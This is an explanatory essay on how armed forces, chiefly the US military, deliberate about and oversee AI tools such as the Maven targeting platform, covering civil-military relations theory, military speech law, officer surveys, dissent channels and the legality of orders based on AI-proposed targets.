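# Debate and oversight of military AI under command hierarchy and secrecy

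## Who decides how armed forces use AI

Military AI is software that armed forces use to read intelligence, plan operations, steer weapons and do office work. Most of it is built with machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The same people who make other military decisions make decisions about this software, from elected leaders down through officials and commanders to the soldier or analyst at a screen. Military lawyers, legislators, judges, reporters and voters also have some claim to question those decisions, and how much there is to question depends on what the software does.

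### Three uses

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises, and a human makes the decision. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described in his testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record*, how image-recognition models first picked out objects of interest in that video. The current system shows the same display to forward units, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President.

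Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped write its AI policy, described to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, how the models have improved. In 2019, he said, a model could count 20 people in a drone photograph. A current one can also detect that none of them were there the day before, list the weapons near them, and recommend which aircraft or artillery within range should strike. US forces used Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which they hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

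An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall, and killed three civilians with its debris. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck and those from several other attacks, and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times report cited in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company does not sell in Russia but resellers do supply, as Ruberry noted in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The finding comes from one side in the war, and the computer shows that the drone could process images in flight, but not which choices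 the Russians had left to it. A Ukrainian arms maker has made a similar claim, saying that drones attacked soldiers on their own in a trial near Bakhmut, according to ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026).

Weapons with some autonomy are older than modern AI. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler (2025) argued that those using AI for targeting or battlefield decisions should be treated as a separate class because they risk unplanned escalation, are unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings and erode human oversight. American policy does not forbid such weapons but, according to Allen, subjects them to extra technical and procedural scrutiny.

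The remaining use is the general chatbot on a military network. In December 2025, Pentagon officials announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, while a contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the models were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data and that the military's ChatGPT was meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The portal had more than two million users in one week that September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

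These uses overlap. Stanley told Congress that the portal's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, already offer real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, a more consequential task than filling in travel forms. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described another Pentagon project, Agent Network, which is meant to embed such agents in command systems like Maven. For oversight, the type of program therefore matters less than what a person does with its output and how much that person is left to decide.

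### From political leader to operator

The chain of command is the line of authority along which orders go down and reports go up. In the United States, it runs by statute from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, senior officers who are each responsible for a region or a function. Below them, it passes through successive headquarters to the operator. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the President but commands no forces.

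In democratic theory, the public stands above the President. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes a nested delegation in which citizens give authority to a government, which gives the military the task of providing security by force. Civilian control is the government's ability to get the military policy it wants from the organisation that holds the weapons. Congress shares this control with the President and the Secretary. The President and the Secretary govern the use of force, including strategy and rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may fire), while Congress has direct power over the size, equipment and organisation of the forces. A targeting platform falls into both areas because it is equipment that also shapes how commanders use force.

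Decisions to adopt a system follow a separate route, from the department's leaders down to the armed services. In January 2026 the department released an AI strategy under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with seven "pace-setting projects" for Stanley's office to lead. The office had reported to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the move would make AI less prominent, but a senior official in the office told Federal News Network that it had made the work faster and more prominent. In March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, a standing acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year. The armed services then buy access and hand out accounts. The Marine Corps, for example, widened its licence from 1 October, as Vincent (2026)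 reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

A decision to use the system goes down the operational chain. The President authorises a campaign, the Secretary and the combatant commander turn it into plans and rules of engagement, staffs draw up targets with the software's help, a commander approves them, and an operator carries out the strike. The operator receives orders through this chain, but the software comes through the acquisition process. An officer who thinks one proposed target is wrong can raise it with the commander who is about to approve it, but a complaint that the software proposes bad targets in general has to go to an acquisition official or a technical office, possibly in another command, which settled the matter months before.

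President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions. This leaves open how senior that person must be, how long they have to decide, and what information they have to check an AI's recommendation against.

### Internal and democratic deliberation

Internal deliberation is discussion, objection and advice among military and defence personnel about whether and how to use a system. Democratic deliberation is debate by legislators, courts, press and public that can change what the armed forces are allowed to do. Both can catch errors, but usually different ones. An intelligence analyst may know that a building on the target list became a clinic last year, which a legislator could not be expected to know. But a whole institution can also misjudge questions such as how much risk to civilians is tolerable or how much speed is worth, and people who share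 its habits will struggle to notice.

Legitimate authority comes only from democratic institutions. A military staff has no right to decide what the country will do, even if its members are experts and all agree. The essay *Agency Theory* quotes Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, as saying that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong."

Assigning responsibility for a military action requires both internal deliberation that records who recommended it, who objected and who approved it, and someone outside the forces who can ask a named person to answer for the result. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand attempted this kind of outside questioning at a hearing in April 2026, when she told Hegseth that she had yet to hear him rule out AI making final targeting decisions. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would go further and change the policy, by requiring a human to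 decide when and how autonomous weapons launch.

Officers take part in both conversations, with different duties in each. Samuel Huntington, the political scientist whose work founded the study of civil-military relations, listed three duties: to represent the needs of military security within the government, to advise on the military implications of each course of action, and to carry out the decision even when it goes violently against their own judgement. Advice sometimes passes from one conversation into the other. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the planned occupation force was too small. This gave Congress a professional judgement it needed, but senior Pentagon officials quickly repudiated him, which showed other officers the risk of giving such advice.

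### How civilians keep control

The underlying difficulty is that a state wants armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. Feaver's *The Civil-military Problematique* gave this difficulty its usual name. Three accounts of how to achieve both strength and subordination have shaped the field.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington argued for giving the military professional autonomy. Under what he called objective control, civilians make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy, and officers accept the limits of their competence. In return, politicians give officers autonomy in operations and tactics. He contrasted this with subjective control, which he thought draws the military into politics and makes it worse at fighting.

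*Agency Theory* argues that if a professional officer is by definition one who submits to civilians, professionalism cannot explain the submission. One reply is that officers obey in exchange for autonomy, but then the bargain explains their obedience, not their professionalism. Huntington's main prediction was that the United States could not sustain the Cold War without turning from liberalism to a more conservative, soldierly outlook, but the country grew more individualistic and still prevailed. Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, has pointed to Lincoln and Churchill, who intervened deeply in military business to good effect, but he hand-picked these cases, so they cannot show that such intervention usually helps.

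AI also makes Huntington's division of labour harder to apply. Suppose a targeting program shows analysts only the objects it scores above a certain confidence level. Setting that level determines how many false alarms the force will accept in order to miss fewer real targets. Although this looks like technical work for officers and engineers, a minister might reasonably expect to make the choice when the false alarms may be people. Huntington's scheme does not clearly assign the decision to either civilians or the military.

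Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, sought civilian control through the military's integration with society. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that war and peace were becoming hard to tell apart and that armies were turning into something like constabularies, so officers should be politically aware and absorb many of the values of the society they serve. He also saw that bureaucracy and dependence on technology were already narrowing officers' professional autonomy, which is still relevant now that they work with software from commercial firms. Shared values may make an officer want to raise the right objection, but Janowitz says little more than Huntington about how civilians would find out, day by day, whether he had done so. Feaver criticized both for this.

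*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) explains military obedience by calculation rather than professional virtue. The theory comes from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different. Here civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. The agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants in the way the principal wants, and "shirking" when it does not, even if it is busy. Inflating estimates of the troops a mission needs is shirking, and so is carrying out an unwelcome order slowly. Advising openly, even strenuously, is not shirking as long as the military then carries out the decision faithfully.

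Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, put Feaver's condition for obedience into words, which reduce to one line. A subordinate complies when

G < d × p × C

Here G is what the subordinate gains by following his own preference instead of the order, d is the probability that somebody detects it, p is the probability that punishment follows detection, and C is the harm the punishment does to him. In an invented example where G is 2, p is one half and C is 10, the expected penalty equals the gain when the detection rate is 40 per cent. He obeys at a rate of 60 per cent, where the expected penalty is 3, but not at 30 per cent, where it is 1.5.

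Within limits, civilians can choose d, the probability that they detect shirking. They can screen officers before promotion, rely on "fire alarms" such as the press, think tanks and rival services, or conduct "police patrols" through audits, hearings and compulsory reports. The more intrusive methods use up staff and expertise and can slow operations. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, from the Ashbrook Center, an American academic institute, argues that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be, and the less likely civilians are to detect shirking. In the example, if inspection becomes more burdensome and d falls from 60 to 30 per cent, an obedient subordinate becomes disobedient, although neither his wishes nor the law has changed.

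Because the terms are multiplied, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero in another. In Sulmasy and Yoo's account of the 1990s, better communications let civilians follow operations in real time and even pick bombing targets in Kosovo, but resistance flourished because President Clinton was too weak politically to punish a figure like General Colin Powell. Truman, by contrast, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) used the same two episodes to examine when civilians punish, whereas Feaver's predecessors in economics had tended to assume that they do. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Yoo had also been a government lawyer in the Bush-era disputes with military lawyers that his article analyses.

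Heavy monitoring also reduces candour. Risa Brooks, whose work on strategic assessment Blankshain reviews, found that civilian dominance kept lines of authority clear in planning for postwar Iraq, but the methods used to enforce it cut short the dialogue between politicians and officers. Civilians who monitor officers too closely may be obeyed but lose their advice.

It is unclear whether AI makes detection easier or harder. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that new technology was increasing what civilians could monitor, and that officers who saw their autonomy disappearing would bargain harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis. A display that reaches from the operator to the President fits the claim about monitoring. But seeing that a strike took place is much easier than finding out whether the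 recommendation behind it was sound, which requires people who understand the model, the data and the target.

One limit of the agency model is that it assumes the military accepts civilians' right to punish it. Feaver does include honour among the things officers care about, and *Principled Agents* (2017) extends the theory by separating the advice phase from the execution phase and by arguing that each service interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. For AI, the larger limit is that the model's inequality concerns whether officers are willing to obey. An analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation because nothing on the screen shows it to be wrong is not disobeying anyone or gaining anything by the mistake. A heavier penalty might make that analyst more anxious but would not supply the missing information.

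The model applies throughout the chain of command. Each superior is a principal to those below, so the problem of finding out what subordinates are doing recurs at every step between the President and the operator. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observed that most senior officers support civilian control but have given little thought to how it works. Rank, opacity and secrecy make that control harder when AI is involved. A junior who doubts a system is under the authority of the person whose decision the doubt calls into question. Even a determined checker can have no grounds for approving or rejecting a machine-learning system's output, because it is difficult to know why the system produced it. Secrecy keeps the evidence from most of the legislators, judges and reporters who might otherwise raise concerns.

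## How rank and discipline limit what personnel say about AI

### One doubt on its way up

Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a model that marks missile launchers in drone images. Over a week she checks 20 of its detections against other images and finds that four are water tankers. The false-alarm rate in the contractor's tests was 5 per cent. If that rate held in her area, four or more errors in 20 would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. She has good reason to report the problem, and she would normally report it to the supervisor who gives her orders.

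Deference may stop her there, because the supervisor outranks her and the commander has endorsed the system. She may also assume that somebody senior already knows about the tankers. In *Loyalty and Dissent* (2019), Barno and Bensahel, a retired American general and a scholar of strategy, observed that in practice the chain of command carries orders down much better than it carries criticism up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 civilian employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers. The sample was small, but these employees could at least resign, which a soldier usually cannot do at short notice.

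If she speaks and the supervisor agrees with her, he has to decide whether to take the matter to the head of the targeting cell, who has a say in his performance report. In the US Army, a senior rater may place fewer than half of the officers of a given grade in the top category. A superior can therefore slow a complainer's career by leaving him out of that category, without punishing him openly or giving a reason. According to Barno and Bensahel, this pressure continues after promotion. New generals hear that they should be team players and "stay in your lane", and appointments to three- and four-star posts depend largely on the opinions of the few officers already at the top. The advice to stay in one's lane is especially hard to apply to AI, because a fault in a targeting model concerns the intelligence staff, the contractor and the acquisition office at once.

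The head of the targeting cell is also under pressure from Hegseth's push for rapid adoption, and an officer who reports a serious fault may seem to be resisting policy. Barno and Bensahel describe an earlier case from the war in Afghanistan, when field commanders asked for commercial mapping software that could predict enemy activity and so reduce casualties from roadside bombs. Generals in the Pentagon, led by the Army's chief of intelligence, repeatedly refused, to protect the Army's own intelligence system. Reports that criticised the system were destroyed, and most generals in the field kept quiet about its failures even while they looked for substitutes. Palantir made the best-known commercial alternative, and its Maven is now the programme that officials might want to protect.

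If the doubt reaches the programme office, the analyst will lack technical standing. An engineer there will ask how she chose her 20 images. The question is fair, because if she picked detections that already looked odd, he can infer little about the rest from four errors. To settle it, she would need a random sample of outputs, the model's version and its test results, and she may have no right to see any of them. In *From Reliability to Fit*, published in the Army War College's journal, Pfaff (2026) pointed to a harder problem with software that predicts or plans. People can in principle go back and check whether a vehicle was a launcher, but a forecast of what the enemy intends may remain open to dispute even after the event. Someone who doubts a forecasting tool may therefore never have evidence as clear as the four water tankers.

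A warning can be lost as it moves up the chain even when people are fairly candid. If the analyst, the supervisor, the head of the cell and the commander each have a 70 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the programme office 24 per cent of the time. It may also be weakened along the way, so that "the model mistakes water tankers for launchers" becomes "users report some accuracy issues".

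Officers also learn from what happens to their seniors. In August 2025 the administration removed Lieutenant General Jeff Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men*, a retired general presumed that Kruse was removed because he had not echoed President Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated their targets in Iran. He offered no proof of this motive, but even the suspicion can make officers more careful about sending up unwelcome assessments.

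### What military law forbids

None of this requires a lawyer, but the law matters more when the analyst gets no answer and considers raising the problem with colleagues, a journal or a reporter. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American service members, restricts speech in several ways.

Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence for a commissioned officer to use contemptuous words against the President, Congress, the Secretary of Defense and certain other officials. The official manual for courts-martial exempts criticism in a political discussion, even if emphatic, as long as it is not personally contemptuous. An officer may therefore call the policy on autonomous weapons dangerous, but may not call the Secretary a fool for adopting it. The article does not apply to enlisted personnel.

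Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order or regulation, or to be derelict in one's duties. It restricts a great deal of speech because it applies to orders and regulations that limit what personnel may say, such as an order not to discuss a system with reporters. In 2021 Lieutenant Colonel Stuart Scheller, a Marine, posted videos attacking senior leaders over the withdrawal from Afghanistan and continued after he was ordered to stop. He pleaded guilty to violating Article 92, among other charges, and received a reprimand and a fine.

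Prepublication review is one of the rules that can be enforced under Article 92. Defense Department personnel who want to publish on military matters generally have to submit the text first. Reviewers check it for classified and other protected information and, for serving personnel, for conflicts with official policy. An author who wants clearance before a deadline has an incentive to write about AI in general and leave out a specific model's name and error rate.

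Article 134, the "general article", is the vaguest. It punishes "all disorders and neglects to the prejudice of good order and discipline", along with conduct that discredits the forces. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Levy* (1974) is the leading case on how far such an article can restrict speech. Howard Levy was an Army doctor in South Carolina who refused an order to train Special Forces medical aides in dermatology, citing his medical ethics. He also told enlisted personnel that black soldiers should refuse to go to Vietnam, or refuse to fight if the Army sent them. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to dismissal, loss of pay and three years' confinement. A federal appeals court found Article 134 and the companion article on conduct unbecoming an officer unconstitutionally vague. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–3.

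Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, reasoned that the military differs from civilian society, so Congress may write broader and more flexible rules for soldiers than for civilians. He quoted an 1890 decision: "An army is not a deliberative body. It is the executive arm." He held that the articles were not too vague, because military custom, earlier rulings and the examples in the manual gave them enough content. Levy's own conduct fell so plainly within them that he could not challenge them on behalf of people whose cases might be doubtful. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects soldiers, but held that it applies differently to them. Speech that a civilian government can tolerate loses its protection if it weakens soldiers' response to commands that put their lives at risk. Justice Potter Stewart dissented and thought that ordinary soldiers would have to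 guess what the articles meant.

The decision leaves the analyst considerable room to object. The majority relied on military court rulings that confine Article 134 to conduct that directly and palpably harms discipline. Those courts had also held that the article does not cover every objection to government policy. Nothing in the case would stop her from telling her supervisor, or his superior, that the model is wrong about the water tankers. If the commander ordered the cell to use the model and she then urged her colleagues to refuse, her position would be much closer to that of Levy, an officer who urged enlisted men to refuse combat.

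Many remarks fall in between, such as a post on a unit's message board saying that nobody should believe the model's output. The majority conceded that "sizable areas of uncertainty" might remain, and relied on custom to settle them. A cautious person who cannot tell which remarks are punishable will also avoid some that are allowed. The code also lets a commander punish minor offences without a court-martial. For an officer, this non-judicial punishment can include 60 days' restriction and some loss of pay, although the accused may demand a trial instead. Rehnquist noted that the government is often a soldier's employer and landlord as well as her lawgiver.

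Retired officers have more freedom to speak, but how much more is unsettled. In 2026 Hegseth tried to reduce the retired rank of Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain, over public statements, including a reminder about the law on military orders. Judge Richard Leon blocked the move in February, writing that no court had extended the limits on serving members' speech to retirees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* that the opinion might persuade other judges but did not bind them. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that a judge at the appeal hearing in May said the panel was unlikely to decide what test should apply to retirees.

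Leon valued retired members' "distinct perspective and specialized expertise", according to *Kelly v. Hegseth*, an account by States United, which represented former military leaders supporting Kelly. On AI this expertise goes out of date quickly. A general who retired in 2022 can speak with authority about how staffs treat bad news, but has probably never used the current version of Maven, and the people who have used it are still subject to the code.

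### Officers who support systems they distrust

Surveys can reveal some of what serving officers do not say in meetings. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were majors, colonels and their naval equivalents, the ranks from which future generals and admirals come. He randomly assigned them to five groups (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Four read about a military AI system used either on the battlefield or at the strategic level, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline scenario that specified neither the level of use nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

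Strategic AI under machine oversight did worst, with trust 18.8 per cent lower and support 18.3 per cent lower than in the baseline group. When humans oversaw the strategic system, trust fell by only 10.5 per cent. Surprisingly, officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare", more than any of the other three kinds, and significantly more than they trusted it. He inferred that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences.

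That is a plausible reading, but respondents were not asked whether they felt obliged. An officer might support a system he distrusts because he expects testing to improve it, or because he thinks the enemy will field one anyway. The result also compares average ratings, so it does not show what share of officers would approve a system while privately distrusting it. The respondents were a convenience sample of people Lushenko could reach, so they do not represent the whole force.

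His other experiment, in the same month at the same colleges, tested what makes officers trust a system. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems whose features varied at random, and nearly 100 officers produced more than 800 ratings, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. Raising precision from moderate to the maximum increased trust by 0.11, while full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with shared human control. The highest level of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31. International regulation increased it by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and whether an adversary had the same technology made no clear difference.

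"I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one respondent wrote, but added that AI was a big part of the future. Lushenko noted that such officers may have no choice about adopting it once politicians and senior commanders have decided, although their rank gives them some say over development, training and how units use it. These results suggest that officers do not accept whatever a machine produces. They also make the lost warning more serious, because if officers trust a system more when they believe it is precise, they will trust one that a contractor says has a 5 per cent error rate even where the real rate is 20 per cent.

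The surveys were anonymous or stripped of names, and the officers were at college, away from their commands. The surveys show that officers hold doubts and will express them to a researcher. Neither experiment tested how often the same officers would repeat those doubts to a commander who wanted the system.

### Where officers disagree in public

American officers do criticise military AI in print, sometimes sharply. In an August 2026 article in one of the Army's own journals, Pfaff argued that the armed forces put too much weight on whether a model is reliable. Drawing on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, he warned that AI can be most dangerous when it seldom fails, because people stop paying attention. He also criticised the military's hierarchical roles and fixed staff procedures, which he wrote are good at producing action but less good at revising the assessment behind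 it.

The Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), an issue of a journal published at West Point, included a cadet's essay on the danger of an "artificial institution" and an article arguing that the Pentagon was not ready for the generative AI it was using. In the same issue, Adam Ropelewski supported the Army's adoption of AI but warned that relying too much on its recommendations could weaken leaders' initiative. He wanted the Army to draw on sergeants and junior leaders for innovation. The institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputed the assumption, behind much official reassurance, that a person watching in real time can reliably correct a faulty system. Within months of the fighting in the Iran campaign, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) discussed the campaign's use of Claude through Maven in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published outside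 the official journals.

Some commanders have also urged caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets, but only if humans were confident that violence would fall where they intended. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* set his remarks beside Hegseth's demand for systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the outlet that the public often underestimates the military's caution about new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets.

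Commanders have a strong motive to listen, for the reason Toner gives. But Bradley is a four-star admiral, he stated a principle few would dispute, and he named no faulty system. Journal authors are similarly free to argue that human override is a weak safeguard, because they can do so without disclosing a model's classified error rate or criticising the colonel who approved it. Such debate can change doctrine over several years, but it is too slow and too general for the problem with the tankers.

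Chinese military authors also publish disagreements about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. In them, experts from the armed forces and the defence industry described poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders might not be able to trust. The Chinese armed forces answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders have made "intelligentised" warfare a goal. These experts mostly accepted the goal and argued about the obstacles, and some may have described gaps to win funding for fixing them. Their frankness suggests that a military can tolerate technical criticism without allowing any political challenge. Lively professional journals in the United States are therefore only weak evidence of democratic deliberation, though they are good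 evidence that the military deliberates internally.

### The German citizen in uniform

West Germany designed its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, in the 1950s in reaction to the obedience of German soldiers under Nazism. Wolf Graf von Baudissin, an officer who helped plan them, developed the doctrine of *Innere Führung*, roughly "leadership from within", which is still the Bundeswehr's official philosophy. Its ideal soldier is a "citizen in uniform", who obeys out of an understanding of what the force defends and keeps a citizen's rights while serving.

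Germany's Soldiers Act gives soldiers the same civic rights as everyone else, and military needs can limit those rights only through duties based in law. Soldiers may not campaign for a political cause on duty, but the act expressly protects their right to give an opinion in conversation with comrades. They elect representatives whom commanders must involve in some personnel and everyday service matters. They may also join a union, whereas American federal law forbids serving personnel to join a military union. German soldiers can also take a concern directly to a commissioner appointed by parliament.

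*Parker v. Levy* starts from obedience and allows as much speech as it can accommodate, whereas the German act starts from the citizen's rights and limits them as duty requires. The difference is smaller in practice, because German soldiers must carry out orders fully, conscientiously and at once, and must keep official secrets. Officers and sergeants must also show restraint in what they say so that subordinates continue to trust them. A German analyst who found the water tankers would have a firmer right to speak about them, but her promotion would still depend on a superior's assessment, and the doctrine would not give her access to the contractor's test data.

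### The case for hierarchy

Armies have reasons to limit argument, and some apply especially to AI. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign, and the campaign would have been much slower if every doubt had stopped a strike until someone resolved it. Delay can also get people killed, because a commander who switched the model off for a week in the example, where 16 of the 20 detections were correct, might leave real launchers free to fire.

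The commander may also know things that the analyst does not. Another cell may already be comparing every detection with radar data and removing the tankers, in which case she is right about the model's errors but wrong about the danger they pose. Someone has to weigh her report against the other information and decide. If one person decides, the public can hold that person accountable, whereas a staff vote on targets would spread responsibility too widely for that.

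Obedience also serves democracy. Officers who quietly blocked an AI system that an elected government had lawfully chosen would be overriding voters, as would officers who used one it had forbidden. The majority in *Parker* relied on this when it described the military's function as carrying out the policies of its civilian superiors. Justice Harry Blackmun, concurring, warned that the early Soviet army's experiment with lax discipline had shown how it can ruin a fighting force.

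These arguments are strong once a commander has decided, but they give much less reason to discourage criticism beforehand, and the argument from democracy requires such criticism. Hegseth cannot decide whether a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent is acceptable if everyone below him reports 5 per cent. The usual compromise is to speak freely before a decision and obey after it. For a single strike, however, there may be only a few minutes for advice, and officials have already chosen the model by then. To be useful, the analyst's candid advice has to come when staff test, select and update the software.

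### Red teams and anonymous reports

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses. Barno and Bensahel proposed that generals and admirals form such teams to argue against major programmes before the services commit to them. The assignment makes deference much less of a problem, because members who criticise the programme are obeying orders. But if the programme's chief writes their performance reports, they will learn how much they can criticise it without hurting their careers, so somebody outside the programme has to rate them. To assess a targeting model, the team would also need the test data, random samples of the model's output, and the right to report to an official who can delay its use.

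Even a well-protected red team can become a formality. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more original thinking in others than people told to play devil's advocate. This suggests staffing a red team partly with people who already have doubts, including analysts who have used the model in the field.

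Barno and Bensahel also recommended structured debates, such as the series that Brad Carson, then under secretary of the Army, held for senior staff in 2014. In one, Major General H.R. McMaster and an opponent argued over whether land warfare was dead. That format suits a broad question, such as how far to automate targeting. Barno and Bensahel wanted a confidential dissent channel like the State Department's for serious individual objections, with a separate one for generals and admirals. Such a channel lets personnel bypass their immediate superior, but the senior leader who receives the objection can still ignore it.

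Anonymous technical feedback would suit the water tanker case better. An analyst could press a button to mark a detection as wrong, and the system would store the image and the model version but not her name. If 50 analysts each checked 20 detections and found errors at the same rate, the programme office would have 200 errors in 1,000 cases, which an engineer could not easily dismiss as one person's bad luck. The office would also need to know how many detections analysts had checked and found correct, because it could not calculate an error rate from complaints alone. Commanders could solve this by ordering analysts to review a random sample each day. Rank would then encourage candour, because an analyst who kept quiet would be disobeying an order.

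Anonymous reporting has weaknesses. On a night shift of three people, everyone may know who pressed the button, and an engineer cannot ask an anonymous reporter what else was in the picture. American civil aviation has a better arrangement. Pilots and controllers send confidential safety reports to NASA, which neither licenses nor disciplines them. NASA's staff can call the reporter with questions, then remove identifying details before sharing the lesson. A military version would need an equally independent recipient with the right clearances. Training personnel to question AI outputs, which some legislators want to require by law, would help make the reports more accurate.

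Personnel can use an error-reporting button to flag particular outputs, but not to object that a staff approving hundreds of targets a day cannot check them properly, or that the force should not use the system for this purpose at all. An analyst with either objection still has to raise it with her supervisor under her own name.

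## Refusing orders and reporting wrongdoing when AI is involved

### Lawful and manifestly unlawful orders

American military law requires a service member to obey a lawful order even if she thinks it is wrong and her objections have failed. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer carries up to five years' confinement, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Courts-martial presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and under the official manual a subordinate disobeys such an order at her peril.

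A service member who doubts that an order is lawful cannot get a binding ruling in advance. In *United States v. New* (2001), which concerned an Army medic who refused to wear United Nations insignia, the highest US military court held that the trial judge decides whether an order was lawful. Anyone who refuses an order therefore has to predict how a judge will rule months later.

The presumption does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, one so plainly illegal that a subordinate must refuse it. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, made defendants responsible for crimes they committed under orders but let the judges reduce the punishment. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires American troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Protect Democracy's *Amicus Brief* (2026) cited both texts in the court case over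 Senator Kelly's remarks on illegal orders.

A subordinate who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless she knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon in the 1968 massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, said he had followed his captain's orders. The military courts upheld his murder conviction because anyone of ordinary sense would know that killing unarmed, captive villagers is illegal.

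Many orders fall between the plainly lawful and the manifestly unlawful. The law will usually excuse a subordinate who obeys such an order in good faith, even if it turns out to be illegal, but it can punish one who refuses if the order turns out to be lawful. Subordinates therefore have a strong reason to obey when in doubt, and an order based on an AI's output is likely to leave them in doubt.

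### An order to strike a target that software proposed

Suppose a drone operator receives an order to destroy a vehicle that a program has marked as a missile launcher. She sees a map reference, an image with a box around the vehicle, a confidence score and the commander's approval. The program's recommendation has no legal force, and she could ignore it without disobeying anyone, but the commander's approval turns it into an order.

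That order looks lawful, because armed forces may attack missile launchers. If the vehicle is really a water tanker, the commander has made a mistake of fact, which is not normally a war crime if it is honest and reasonable. But the law of war requires him to take feasible steps to verify a target, and he may have broken it if he relied on the program alone. The operator cannot tell from her screen whether anyone checked the program's result. The commander's staff may have compared the image with radar data, or nobody may have looked at it for more than a few seconds.

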